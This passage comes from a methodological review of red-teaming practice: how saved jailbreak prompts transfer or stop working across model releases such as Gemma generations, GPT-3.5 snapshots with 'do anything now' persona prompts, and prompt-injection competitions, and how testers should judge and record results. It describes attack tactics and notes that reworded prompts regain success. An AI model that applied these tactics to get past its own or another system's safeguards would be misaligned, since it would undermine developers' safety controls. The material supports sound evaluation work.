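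Attacks on Phi-3 Mini succeeded mostly in the early tries, which Topol interprets as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. But every try started a new conversation, so earlier tries couldn't have weakened the safeguards. A simpler explanation is that the requests varied in difficulty. The easier ones succeeded early and weren't tried again, which left the harder ones for later tries.

This kind of mixture also affects how a tester should report the results. Two collections of 100 prompts can both have a 10% success rate on a single run, even if every prompt in the first works one time in ten, while in the second ten prompts always work and 90 never do. After ten runs, about 65 prompts in the first collection will have worked at least once, but still only ten in the second. The tester can tell the two apart only by keeping a count for each prompt. Stopping at the first success saves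 money if the only question is whether a prompt still works at all, but it gives a poor estimate of how often it works.

### Checking the judge and choosing a baseline

The tester should write down the criterion for success before the replay and apply it to both models. Repeated runs give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly counts a share f of harmless responses as successes, a prompt that never works has a 1 − (1 − f)^k chance of at least one false success in k runs. At 3.9%, the lowest rate in Mu's comparison of judges, 29 runs would produce a false success for 68% of prompts that no longer work, though probably for fewer if most responses were plain refusals. If one success is enough to count a prompt as working, a person should read the response that the judge counted as a success.

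Testers also need to check the judge against a sample of responses that people have labelled. Chu and colleagues had three people label 640 randomly chosen responses, and the judge matched the majority label for 94.8% of them. Topol's judge did much worse on 749 responses from an existing data set. It agreed with the human label for 76.5%, disagreed for 17.1% and gave an inconclusive rating for the rest. The sample should include responses that the judge counted as failed attacks, or the tester won't find the successful ones that the judge missed. It should also include responses from both models, because a judge that rates the old model's short refusals correctly may make more mistakes if the new model writes long, harmless answers instead.

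A further check is to send each harmful request on its own, without the jailbreak text. In tests by Chu and colleagues, these plain questions succeeded 41% of the time on average. The researchers also tested Llama 3 with prompts they had prepared for another model, Vicuna. These prompts succeeded 28% of the time on average, while the plain questions succeeded 39% of the time. The jailbreak text had made Llama 3 less likely to answer, so the 28% does not show substantial transfer.

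The plain questions also show why a tester should report results by harm category. They succeeded 94% of the time in a category about disclosing the use of AI, but only 6% in one about hate and harassment. A collection's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which requests people happened to save. The tester should also give the number of prompts in each category, since some may contain only a few.

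### Attacks replayed across four generations of Gemma

Mitra tested how well attacks carry over between four generations of Google's Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. An automated search looked for attacks on each generation and kept the highest-scoring one for each combination of attack style, text encoding and harm category. A refusal scored zero, a harmless answer scored 0.1 or 0.3, and a harmful answer scored 0.7 or 1, depending on whether it addressed the request. An attack counted as a success if it scored at least 0.7.

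Mitra ran the search three times per generation with different random seeds, which produced 12 archives, and then replayed each archive on the three other generations, for 36 replays in all. The models ran at temperature 0 on the same type of hardware, and the same judge scored everything.

In the November 2026 revision of the study, between 12.3% and 33.7% of the archived attacks drew a harmful answer from the generation on which the search had found them. On other generations, the rate was between 1.4% and 7.9%. Mitra also sent 400 harmful requests to each generation without any search, which provides a baseline. For three of the receiving generations, the results were:

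| Receiving model | Attacks found on this model | Attacks found on other generations | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks did worse than the plain requests. Mitra doesn't make this comparison, and it is rough because the plain requests had a different mix of categories and each model received them only once. But it provides no evidence that attacks found on one generation helped much against another.

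The low rate on Gemma 4 doesn't show that Google had fixed the weaknesses found in earlier generations. Few of the attacks found on Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 worked on Gemma 1 either, and Google couldn't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that were found later. Attacks seem to have been specific to the model on which the search found them, whether they were replayed on a newer model or an older one. Mitra therefore treats the low transfer to Gemma 4 as weaker evidence of general safety gains than the first version of the paper had suggested.

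The attacks that carried over also differed depending on which archives they came from. Mitra used Jaccard similarity to compare the successful cells from the three sets of archives replayed on Gemma 3. This is the number of cells two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, and it ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. For example, two sets of ten cells with four in common would score 4/16, or 0.25. When two sets share a cell, the same kind of attack worked in both, though the prompts would usually differ.

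The drop in success rate varied widely by category. On attacks found by searching each model directly, the success rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4, while for misinformation it fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%. Some of these figures are unstable. Copyright had 36 cells, and the three searches on Gemma 4 produced 1, 25 and 1 successes. Replay results are even harder to break down by category, because 1.4% to 7.9% of a full grid of 288 cells is only 4 to 23 attacks.

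The study also covers only one family of models, and the models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so the effects of size and training can't be separated. Three searches per generation are too few for a difference between two generations to reach conventional statistical significance. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. This limit applies to Mitra's finding that Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2, even though every Gemma 3 search had a higher success rate than every Gemma 2 search.

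The judge's reliability is a bigger worry. When a second, larger judge re-scored 52 responses, the two agreed only weakly on which were harmful, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The kappa is low partly because Mitra chose responses that the first judge had scored highly, which left few harmless ones for the judges to agree on. But the second judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels for cybercrime, compared with 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright. Attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded most often in the last two categories, so the evidence for its remaining weaknesses depends on the least reliable labels.

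The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, which overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. It reported success rates of 44% to 46% for attacks replayed on Gemma 3, and 49% to 52% on Gemma 1, but the judge rated most of those responses harmless. Summaries that give transfer rates of around 50% for Gemma use these old figures.

*REPRO* (2026), by contrast, reports that attacks found on earlier versions of a model family often succeeded on later ones with minimal adaptation, but it gives no transfer rates.

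### Which tests in *Robustness Over Time* are replays

Liu and colleagues covered many more models. Liu and colleagues list 33 versions from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and found that upgrades did not consistently make models more robust. The paper contains several kinds of test, however, and only some of them send the same input to every version:

| Test | What the model receives | Same inputs for every version? |
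|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Questions or instructions altered to cause a wrong label | Yes |
| Hallucination | A correct answer and an invented one to choose between | Yes |
| Weekly checks | The misclassification inputs | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts that automated methods revise using the target's responses | No |

The jailbreak test is therefore a fresh search on each version. It measures how easily three automated methods could break a model, but not how many of the prompts that broke one version would work on the next. The tests with fixed inputs don't measure this either, because they don't involve getting past a refusal.

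The results show why a replay needs ordinary inputs as a control. On a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, one GPT-3.5 version scored 3.8% when the instructions had been altered, while the other two scored 55.6% and 43.0%. With unaltered inputs, the same version scored 18.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the others scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Liu and colleagues found that it often failed to follow the required answer format, so most of its poor score had little to do with the attack.

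Guessing would score 50% on the hallucination test. Several Llama and Qwen models scored close to that, so small differences between their versions are weak evidence of a real change.

The newest GPT-4o version resisted the automated jailbreak methods better overall than its predecessors. The newest 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the best of its group at refusing plain harmful requests, but it did worse than earlier versions once the automated methods began revising the prompts. A tester who replayed only plain requests would have seen Qwen improve and missed the decline.

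Liu and colleagues also tried to reproduce this unevenness by further training a Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at three of the classification tasks. The experiment used one small model and one data set, but it shows that training can improve one kind of robustness while harming another.

The fixed inputs came mostly from public data sets, so some models may have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues thought much overlap was unlikely, but they couldn't check the training data for the GPT and Llama models. Any public prompt collection could have the same problem.

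### Earlier replays on commercial models

Two older studies replayed jailbreaks or similar prompts on changing commercial models. In one, later published as *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024. When OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to the newer snapshot in February, handwritten templates and most methods that disguised or translated the request became much less effective. GPT-4's name kept pointing to the same snapshot, and its results changed little. This makes GPT-4 a useful control, since a change in the judge or the test set-up would probably have affected both models.

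Three automated methods, including TAP, remained fairly effective on GPT-3.5. Chu and colleagues don't say whether they generated new prompts for each test or reused the old ones. The result is a reason to save such prompts only if they were reused, because it would then show that prompts from automated methods lasted longer than handwritten ones. If they were new, it shows only that the methods could still find prompts that worked.

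The 2023 HackAPrompt competition collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people. Contestants tried to make a model ignore its instructions and print a set phrase or reveal a secret key. Software could check for the exact text, so the organisers didn't need a judge. Schulhoff and colleagues later reran a sample of the successful ChatGPT prompts on a GPT-3.5 version released after the competition, and the prompts did poorly. They attribute this largely to OpenAI's updates. Chance may also have played a part, because they had already found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

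The models in both studies are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. More recently, in *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) tested a disclosed jailbreak on a newer commercial model.

### Why the software figures aren't comparable

Java exploits triggered the vulnerability on 83% of vulnerable library versions, while the Gemma attacks worked on other generations at most 7.9% of the time. The two percentages have different denominators, so it doesn't follow that software failures carry over at least ten times as well as adversarial prompts.

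The Java rate excludes versions that the researchers had found to be free of the vulnerability. With those versions included, the rate would be 43%. Nobody can make the same exclusion for Gemma, because no independent test shows whether Gemma 4 still has the weakness that an attack exploited in Gemma 3. An attack may fail because the weakness is gone or because the wording no longer triggers it, and the Gemma transfer rate counts both as failures.

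Even in software, a confirmed set of vulnerable versions is not a random sample. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues caution that their count of Python package versions missing from vulnerability databases is "not a base rate"; measuring one would require auditing every version of every package.

The Gemma denominator also includes attacks that had never worked, whereas every Java exploit had worked on at least one version. The search kept the best attack it found for each cell even if that attack failed, so between 66% and 88% of the archived attacks had failed on the model they were found on. Of the attacks found on Gemma 3, 33.7% worked there and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4. This means at most about 7% of the successful attacks carried over, and fewer did if some of the attacks that worked on Gemma 4 had failed on Gemma 3. That upper limit is small, but it is about three times the published rate of 2.4%.

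The amount of change between versions also differs. Two neighbouring releases of a Java library may share nearly all their code, whereas Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 differ in size and training, so replaying prompts between them is a harder test. Two snapshots of one model from a few months apart would be closer to the library case.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by reporting the counts along with the percentage. Suppose 600 of a team's 1,000 saved prompts still work when rerun on the old model, and 150 of those 600 also work on the new one. The transfer rate is 15% of the saved prompts, or 25% of those that still worked on the old model. The second figure better measures what changed between the models. Prompts that fail on the old model but work on the new one need a separate count, because they may be the first sign that the new model is worse in some respect.

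## Why some saved prompts stop working and others do not

A prompt that fails on a new model may not have been reliable on the old one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, replayed the saved inputs from each of 62 successful attacks three times on each of three models. A saved attack worked in 67.2% of trials on the model it had originally succeeded against and in 11.8% of trials on the other two. About a third of the replays on the original model therefore failed, though the replays used a conservative criterion for success.

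A saved prompt may still work on the old model but fail on the new one for five main reasons. The new model or a filter may recognise the prompt's wording. The developer may have trained the model against the tactic. Retraining for another purpose may have changed the model's behaviour. Someone may have changed a filter outside the model. The new model may also be more capable and interpret the prompt differently.

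### Recognised wording

The best-known case dates from 2023, when people shared jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites. Most were wrappers, text placed around a request. One famous family of wrappers told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of these prompts for *Do Anything Now* and grouped related ones into communities. They tested 55 prompts from 11 major communities and 129 from smaller ones on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered the forbidden question.

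| 2023 snapshot | Plain questions | Major communities, average | Major communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 major prompts (71%) had success rates below 10%. The model answered the plain questions as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently not made it stricter about the questions themselves. A question was then about four times more likely to get an answer on its own than inside one of the major prompts. The plain rate is high because the set included topics such as legal advice and political campaigning, which the model usually answered.

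Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The model still refused, so they inferred that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

The wrapper was enough to trigger a refusal, whatever the question, so a filter that only checks answers for harmful content can't be the full explanation. But the refusals don't show whether the safeguard was in a filter or in the model. A filter could have matched the text of well-known prompts, one of which had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could also have trained the model to refuse those texts, or to refuse any request to play a character without rules, even when the question was just a sum.

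The wrapper may also have interfered with the task. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked directly but declined when the request was inside a persona prompt, because the task didn't suit the character. Testing the March snapshot on the same sums would have shown whether the November refusals were new.

When Shen and colleagues reworded the major prompts automatically, the average success rate on the November snapshot rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. This suggests that the prompts had been failing partly because of their wording, since training against the whole tactic should have stopped most of the reworded versions too. But the rates stayed well below the 68.5% of March, so wording probably explains only part of the drop. It also took seven to ten attempts on average to beat the original prompt's success rate, so some of the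 gain may have come from the extra tries.

Models normally respond to a prompt's meaning more than its exact words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared ten paraphrases of each of several personas in Llama-2-7B, a small open model. On an internal measure of the model's tendency to refuse, paraphrases of one persona were close together, while different personas were further apart. So if a new model refuses a saved prompt but answers most close paraphrases, recognised wording is a likely cause. Blocking specific wording is a weak defence. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that stricter rules can't eliminate jailbreaks because there are many ways to say the same thing.

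### Training against the tactic

A developer can also train a model on many examples of a tactic, so that it learns to refuse prompts it has never seen. A saved prompt can then fail even if the developer never saw it. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose attacks are used to train other models. Robustness rose above 50% on several types of attack that the training had not included, but many unfamiliar attacks still get through.

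*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the study of Anthropic's models mentioned at the start, found that old disguises such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play templates had almost stopped working. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. The study attributes this to safety training, although a filter could have had the same effect.

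Protection against a tactic can also improve in one release and weaken in a later one. The study used an attacker model to rewrite 7,826 harmful requests to be more persuasive, with one attempt per request. The rewritten requests worked 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. The study used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

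Benchmarks can exaggerate how well such training works. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed attacks from a competition in prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads, in this case emails). Attacks in existing benchmarks succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the saved attacks worked on it. The saved attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The competition had used none of these models, and nobody adapted the attacks to them.

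A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns of this and may have found examples. Across its eight open-weight models, wrapping the same prompts in known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Yet three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the wrapped prompts than to the plain ones, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that these models may be more robust, misread the altered prompts, or react to the form of the jailbreak instead of the request. Errors by the judge or the sampling settings could also explain the lower rates.

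### Retraining with other aims

Retraining a model for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as improving the code it writes or making its answers less evasive, can still change how it responds to saved prompts. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which tracks the security of code written by successive models, cites evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken safety training more in some categories than in others. It found that some newer versions wrote less secure code than older ones, but could not determine why.

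The results for Anthropic's models show how a general change in behaviour can look like a change in robustness. Fable 5 responded to 56.1% of the attack attempts, and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. The success rate of an attack that searches through many versions of a prompt rose from 5.0% to 8.8%. Among attempts that received a response, it rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%, so much of the increase came from Fable 5.1 responding more often. More frequent responses don't explain the result for persuasion, where the success rate among answered attempts rose from 0.7% to 9.5%.

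Untargeted retraining should make some old prompts stop working and others start working. A tester who replays only the prompts that worked on the old model will miss the ones that have started working. The Gemma replays suggest this kind of change, because attacks carried over as poorly to older generations as to newer ones. Mitra lists the training data, the safety-training method and the model's greater capability as possible reasons why Gemma 3 was easier to attack than its predecessor. Separating their effects would require details that Google has not published.

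### A changed filter

The effect of a new filter on a collection of saved prompts depends on which prompts the collection contains. When Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation tool to GPT-3.5, the success rate of the major prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points on average, but that of the most effective prompt fell by 43.1 points. Two other filters each lowered the most effective prompt's rate by about three points or less. Replacing one filter with another could therefore change which saved prompts fail.

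An outside tester might suspect a filter if many prompts stop working on the same day without a new model version, or if the service starts returning empty or identical responses. Neither sign is conclusive. The empty responses from Fable 5, for example, could have come from the model or from a filter. The provider could determine which from its logs.

### A more capable model

Greater capability can make a saved prompt either less or more effective. A more capable model may recognise a disguised harmful request that a weaker one missed, but it may also follow complicated instructions that the weaker one got wrong. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found both tendencies. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, but larger models carried out complicated prompts better and could be more vulnerable once a prompt got past their safety training.

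*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that larger models were much less vulnerable than smaller ones within the Llama and Qwen families. Wrappers still helped attacks on every model, raising the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9, which multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 5 to 18. A request that worked 5% of the time on its own would work 22% to 49% of the time in a wrapper. Results for models outside the two families showed that size alone does not reliably predict vulnerability.

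None of these comparisons isolates capability, because larger and newer models usually have different safety training too. A tester can check capability more directly by giving both models a harmless task in the same format as the saved prompt. If the old model misunderstands the task and the new one completes it, the new one is better at reading that format, which could explain why a prompt that used to fail now works. If both complete it equally well, capability is less likely to explain a change in whether the saved prompt works.

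### What makes a prompt carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) predicted which prompts would work on a second model from how well each prompt worked on the first and how similar the two models were. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, is an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They tested 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, collected ten responses to each, and had a judge score every response from 0 to 1.

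A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses. The prompt counts as successful if any response scores at least 0.5. For example, a prompt that gets one score of 1 and nine scores of 0 has a strength of 0.1 but still counts as successful.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal activity about 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that produced the most similar activity, known as its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is

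neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

If 50 of each instruction's 100 neighbours are the same in two models, the models' similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. If 67 are the same, it is 67/133, or about 0.5. Few pairs in the study scored higher than 0.5.

Angell and colleagues then used a statistic called the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, the AUROC ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and similarity from roughly 0.15 to 0.6. Strength predicted success well for all the most similar pairs and for some dissimilar ones. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter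 when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicts whether it works on the second, so an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of prompts carry over. If only 1% of prompts worked on the second model but those were the strongest on the first, the AUROC would be close to 1. The researchers also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which can hide large differences. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

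In the later version of the paper, prompts that used a persona carried over to other models far more often than prompts that used a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that prompts in ordinary language rely on representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of a particular model.

Measuring similarity this way requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside testers often lack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) instead compares how models behave and uses test results from some models to predict how vulnerable others are. It applies this method to 79 models from 24 providers.

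### What this predicts for an update

The study didn't follow one model through a series of updates, so the following predictions are inferences from its results.

A light update, such as a short round of further training, probably leaves most of a model's representations in place, so strong prompts should keep working and most of those that stop working should be weak ones. The March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 fit this pattern, although it isn't known how much OpenAI changed between them. The prediction fails if the update targets jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless instructions so that it would not reflect refusals. Two models could therefore score as very similar even if one had learned to refuse every saved prompt.

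A small change in the training procedure can also have a large effect. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images altered to act as jailbreaks on models that differed in one detail of training. The images partly carried over to models with extra data or longer training, but not to a model trained in two stages instead of one. Text prompts may behave differently, but a developer should be careful about calling an update minor because only one thing changed.

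A new generation often changes the data, size and training method, so the new model's similarity to the previous one could be high or low. Strong prompts in ordinary language should last longest. The low transfer rates between Gemma generations are compatible with this. Mitra scored attacks at temperature 0, so some may have been weak by Angell and colleagues' measure, which averages over ten varied responses.

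A change of architecture should matter only as far as it changes the model's representations. A model with a new architecture but mostly the same training data might be more similar to its predecessor than one with the old architecture and new data. This is the least certain prediction because all 20 models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models.

### Can a weakness outlast its prompts?

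A software bug stays in a program until someone edits the code that contains it or something that code depends on. If a saved input no longer crashes the program, a developer can check the code to see whether the bug is still there. When a saved prompt stops working on a new language model, developers have to use the model's responses to other prompts to judge whether the weakness remains.

A weakness may remain even if every saved prompt for it fails. Models in one family often share training data and methods, so a new version may have the same gap in its safety training but respond to slightly different wording. The reworded GPT-3.5 prompts are an example. *REPRO* attributes the success of lightly adapted old attacks to weaknesses that persist across a model family, but doesn't measure this systematically.

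In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) conclude that different jailbreaks may use a common mechanism inside models. They calculated how each type of jailbreak typically shifted a model's internal activity. The directions of these shifts mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Counteracting the shift from one type also made some very different types less effective. If the mechanism is shared, blocking a set of saved prompts could leave it available to other prompts. The 2025 probe study suggests otherwise, since predictors trained on some attack methods worked poorly on others.

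Weaknesses also disappear within a developer's own range of models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that attacks asking for help exploiting software flaws worked 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. The study ran the attack methods separately on each model, so outdated prompts don't explain the difference. This is better evidence of an improvement than a failed replay of saved prompts. To claim that a weakness is gone, a developer should therefore show that new prompts using the same tactic also fail.

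### Checks on a failed prompt replay

The developer should first read the full responses. In a sample of confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. A judge that reads only the opening would count many of these as failed attacks.

If the prompt really has stopped working, the developer can run a few tests on both models, with several tries for each:

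- Put harmless content in the same wrapper. If only the new model refuses it, the wrapper itself is now causing refusals.
- Send the original request without the wrapper. If the new model also refuses this more often, it may have become stricter about the subject.
- Check the filter's log to see whether it blocked the prompt or the answer, and repeat the test without the filter if possible.
- Compare results by tactic family, including paraphrases and prompts that failed on the old model.

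Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern. The patterns below are inferences from the evidence above, and one result isn't enough to establish the cause.

| Cause | Harmless content in the wrapper | Close paraphrases | Other prompts with the same tactic | Filter's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised wording | Refused | Many still work | Little change | A block, if the filter recognised it |
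| Training against the tactic | Sometimes refused | Most fail | Most fail | No block |
| Retraining with other aims | Usually answered | Mixed | Some start working, others stop | No block |
| Changed filter | Blocked if the filter reacts to the wrapper | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | A new block |
| More capable model | Answered, perhaps better than before | Similar to the original | Complicated prompts change most | No block |

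Several causes can operate at once. A new release may come with a new filter, and training against one tactic may change how the model responds to others. Testing the old and new models with each other's filters would separate the filter's effect from the model's.

Developers who keep copies of a model from different stages of training can replay the prompt on each copy to find the stage at which it stopped working, much as ClusterFuzz uses old builds to find the change that stopped a crash. If the prompt first failed after safety training, that training probably stopped it, but if it first failed after training on code, the change was probably unintended. The prompt's success rate may rise and fall several times during training, so developers should test every copy instead of assuming a single turning point.

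## Keeping a prompt collection useful over several releases

A team about to test a new release usually has limited time and a folder of prompts that worked on earlier models. It has to decide which prompts to rerun and how long to spend looking for new ones. Both decisions are easier if the team recorded enough about each prompt when it found it.

### The record for each prompt

Some facts about a prompt, such as its discovery date, stay fixed, while others apply only to a single test. The simplest arrangement is to keep one entry per prompt and add a line for each test without overwriting earlier ones.

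| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date found, and on which model | 4 March, release A | Later releases may have had training against it |
| Tactic family and harm category | Fiction; fraud | Lets the team compare related prompts |
| Published or shared | Reported to the developer 10 March; not public | Affects whether a failure means anything |
| Model version | Release B, dated snapshot | A general name can switch to another model |
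| Settings | Temperature 1, provider's system prompt | Either can change the result |
| Filter | On; did not block | Separates the model from the service |
| Successes out of tries | 3 of 29 | One failed try is weak evidence |
| Judge | Name, version, criterion; a person read the 3 successes | Judges change between releases too |

The team should also save the responses, so that it can score them again if it changes its judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a change in a test where an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model in each run. Since its previous report, the company had removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and upgraded one of its graders, so it reran the test on three older models instead of comparing the new model with their old scores.

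The publication field lets testers compare public and unpublished prompts from the same tactic family. If the public prompts fail on the new release while the unpublished ones still work, the developer has probably addressed the known wording but not the tactic. Even an unpublished prompt is not fully private once it has been sent to a hosted model, because it is in the provider's logs.

### How long a prompt stays good

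A saved prompt can serve as a regression check, a starting point for new searches, evidence about the next model, or part of a robustness score. It stays useful longer for some of these purposes than for others.

An adversarial prompt becomes useful as a regression check once it stops succeeding, because the team wants to know if the model's failure comes back. It can stay in the set for years with little effort. The team learns less from an unsuccessful attempt with each release, but a success is informative however old the prompt is.

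A prompt stays useful as a starting point for search for about as long as its tactic works. After the original GPT-3.5 prompts had mostly stopped working, reworded versions regained part of the success rate, so failure on the new release is a poor reason to drop a prompt from this pool.

A saved prompt is useful as evidence about the next model for a much shorter time. It may still be informative after a light update, but the Gemma results give little reason to expect that a prompt that has worked against only one model will work against the next generation.

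In a robustness score, the job that suits it least, a prompt is good only until the developer trains on it.

### Replay and fresh search on Gemma

In Mitra's study, a fresh search on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, but between 4.5% and 6.7% of the attacks in archives from other generations worked on it. The attacks in the Gemma 2 archives had a 19.0% success rate on Gemma 2 itself. A team that only replayed those attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall by about two-thirds or more and might have concluded that Gemma 3 was more resistant.

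That replay puts the old model at a disadvantage, because the search had tailored the attacks to it. Using attacks found on other models removes the disadvantage, but it still wouldn't have revealed that Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 1. Attacks from other generations worked 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which is no lower than on Gemma 3. Under fresh search, Gemma 3 was clearly more vulnerable, at 33.7% compared with 21.3% for Gemma 1.

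A fixed set of 400 plain harmful requests did show the correct direction of change. Gemma 2 gave harmful answers to 5.2% of them (about 21) and Gemma 3 to 11.3% (about 45). That gap is roughly three standard errors, so chance in the selection of requests is unlikely to explain it.

| Test | What it would have suggested about Gemma 3 | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Far safer than Gemma 2 | Noticing when a known failure returns |
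| Plain requests | Less safe than Gemma 2 | Comparing releases cheaply on the same items |
| Fresh search | Less safe than Gemma 2, above all on misinformation | Finding out where the model is weak now |

Only the fresh search could have shown the team much about where to look. Its success rate on misinformation rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, replay (1.4% to 2.8%) and plain requests both correctly suggested that the model was safer than Gemma 3, but fresh search still succeeded 12.3% of the time.

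Replay is popular because it is fast. Each of Mitra's searches ran 200 rounds of 50 attacks and took about four hours, while replaying an archive took about eight minutes. That is a good reason to run the replay first, but not to skip the search.

If 200 saved prompts each fail 29 times out of 29, the team can say that none of them worked under the stated settings, filter and judge, and that each probably works less than one time in ten. It can't say that the developer fixed the underlying weaknesses or that the model resists jailbreaks in general. A new search that finds no working prompts supports the stronger claim that a particular method found nothing within a particular budget, but even this doesn't show that the model is safe.

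### Fixed tests in current system cards

Developers face the same choice, and their system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) show that they combine several kinds of test. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

One of OpenAI's tests is a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that were told to beat its past models. The older models do worse on this set, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat them. The new model would have looked better even if it were equally vulnerable, for the same reason that prompts with a one-in-ten success rate mostly fail when rerun. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These prompts test whether the model has learned more than the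 attacks it trained on, but they don't remove the selection effect, because that attacker was also told to beat older models.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of those prompts were selected because they worked against Sol, the real improvement is smaller than the 32.5-point gap. A test in which attackers adapted to each model's answers over several turns provides better evidence. Astra also outperformed earlier models in that test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

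Fixed tests also saturate, meaning every recent model scores close to the maximum. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason, and Astra has now reached 99.99% on another. Newer attacks still show differences between the models. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, tested the models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases on Astra and 27.0% on Sol.

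A nearly saturated test has little room to show improvement, but it can still reveal a decline. Anthropic sends its models plain harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Claude Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time. The next model, released as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, scored 94.67%, so the share of harmful responses rose from 2.9% to 5.3%. Anthropic notes that its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

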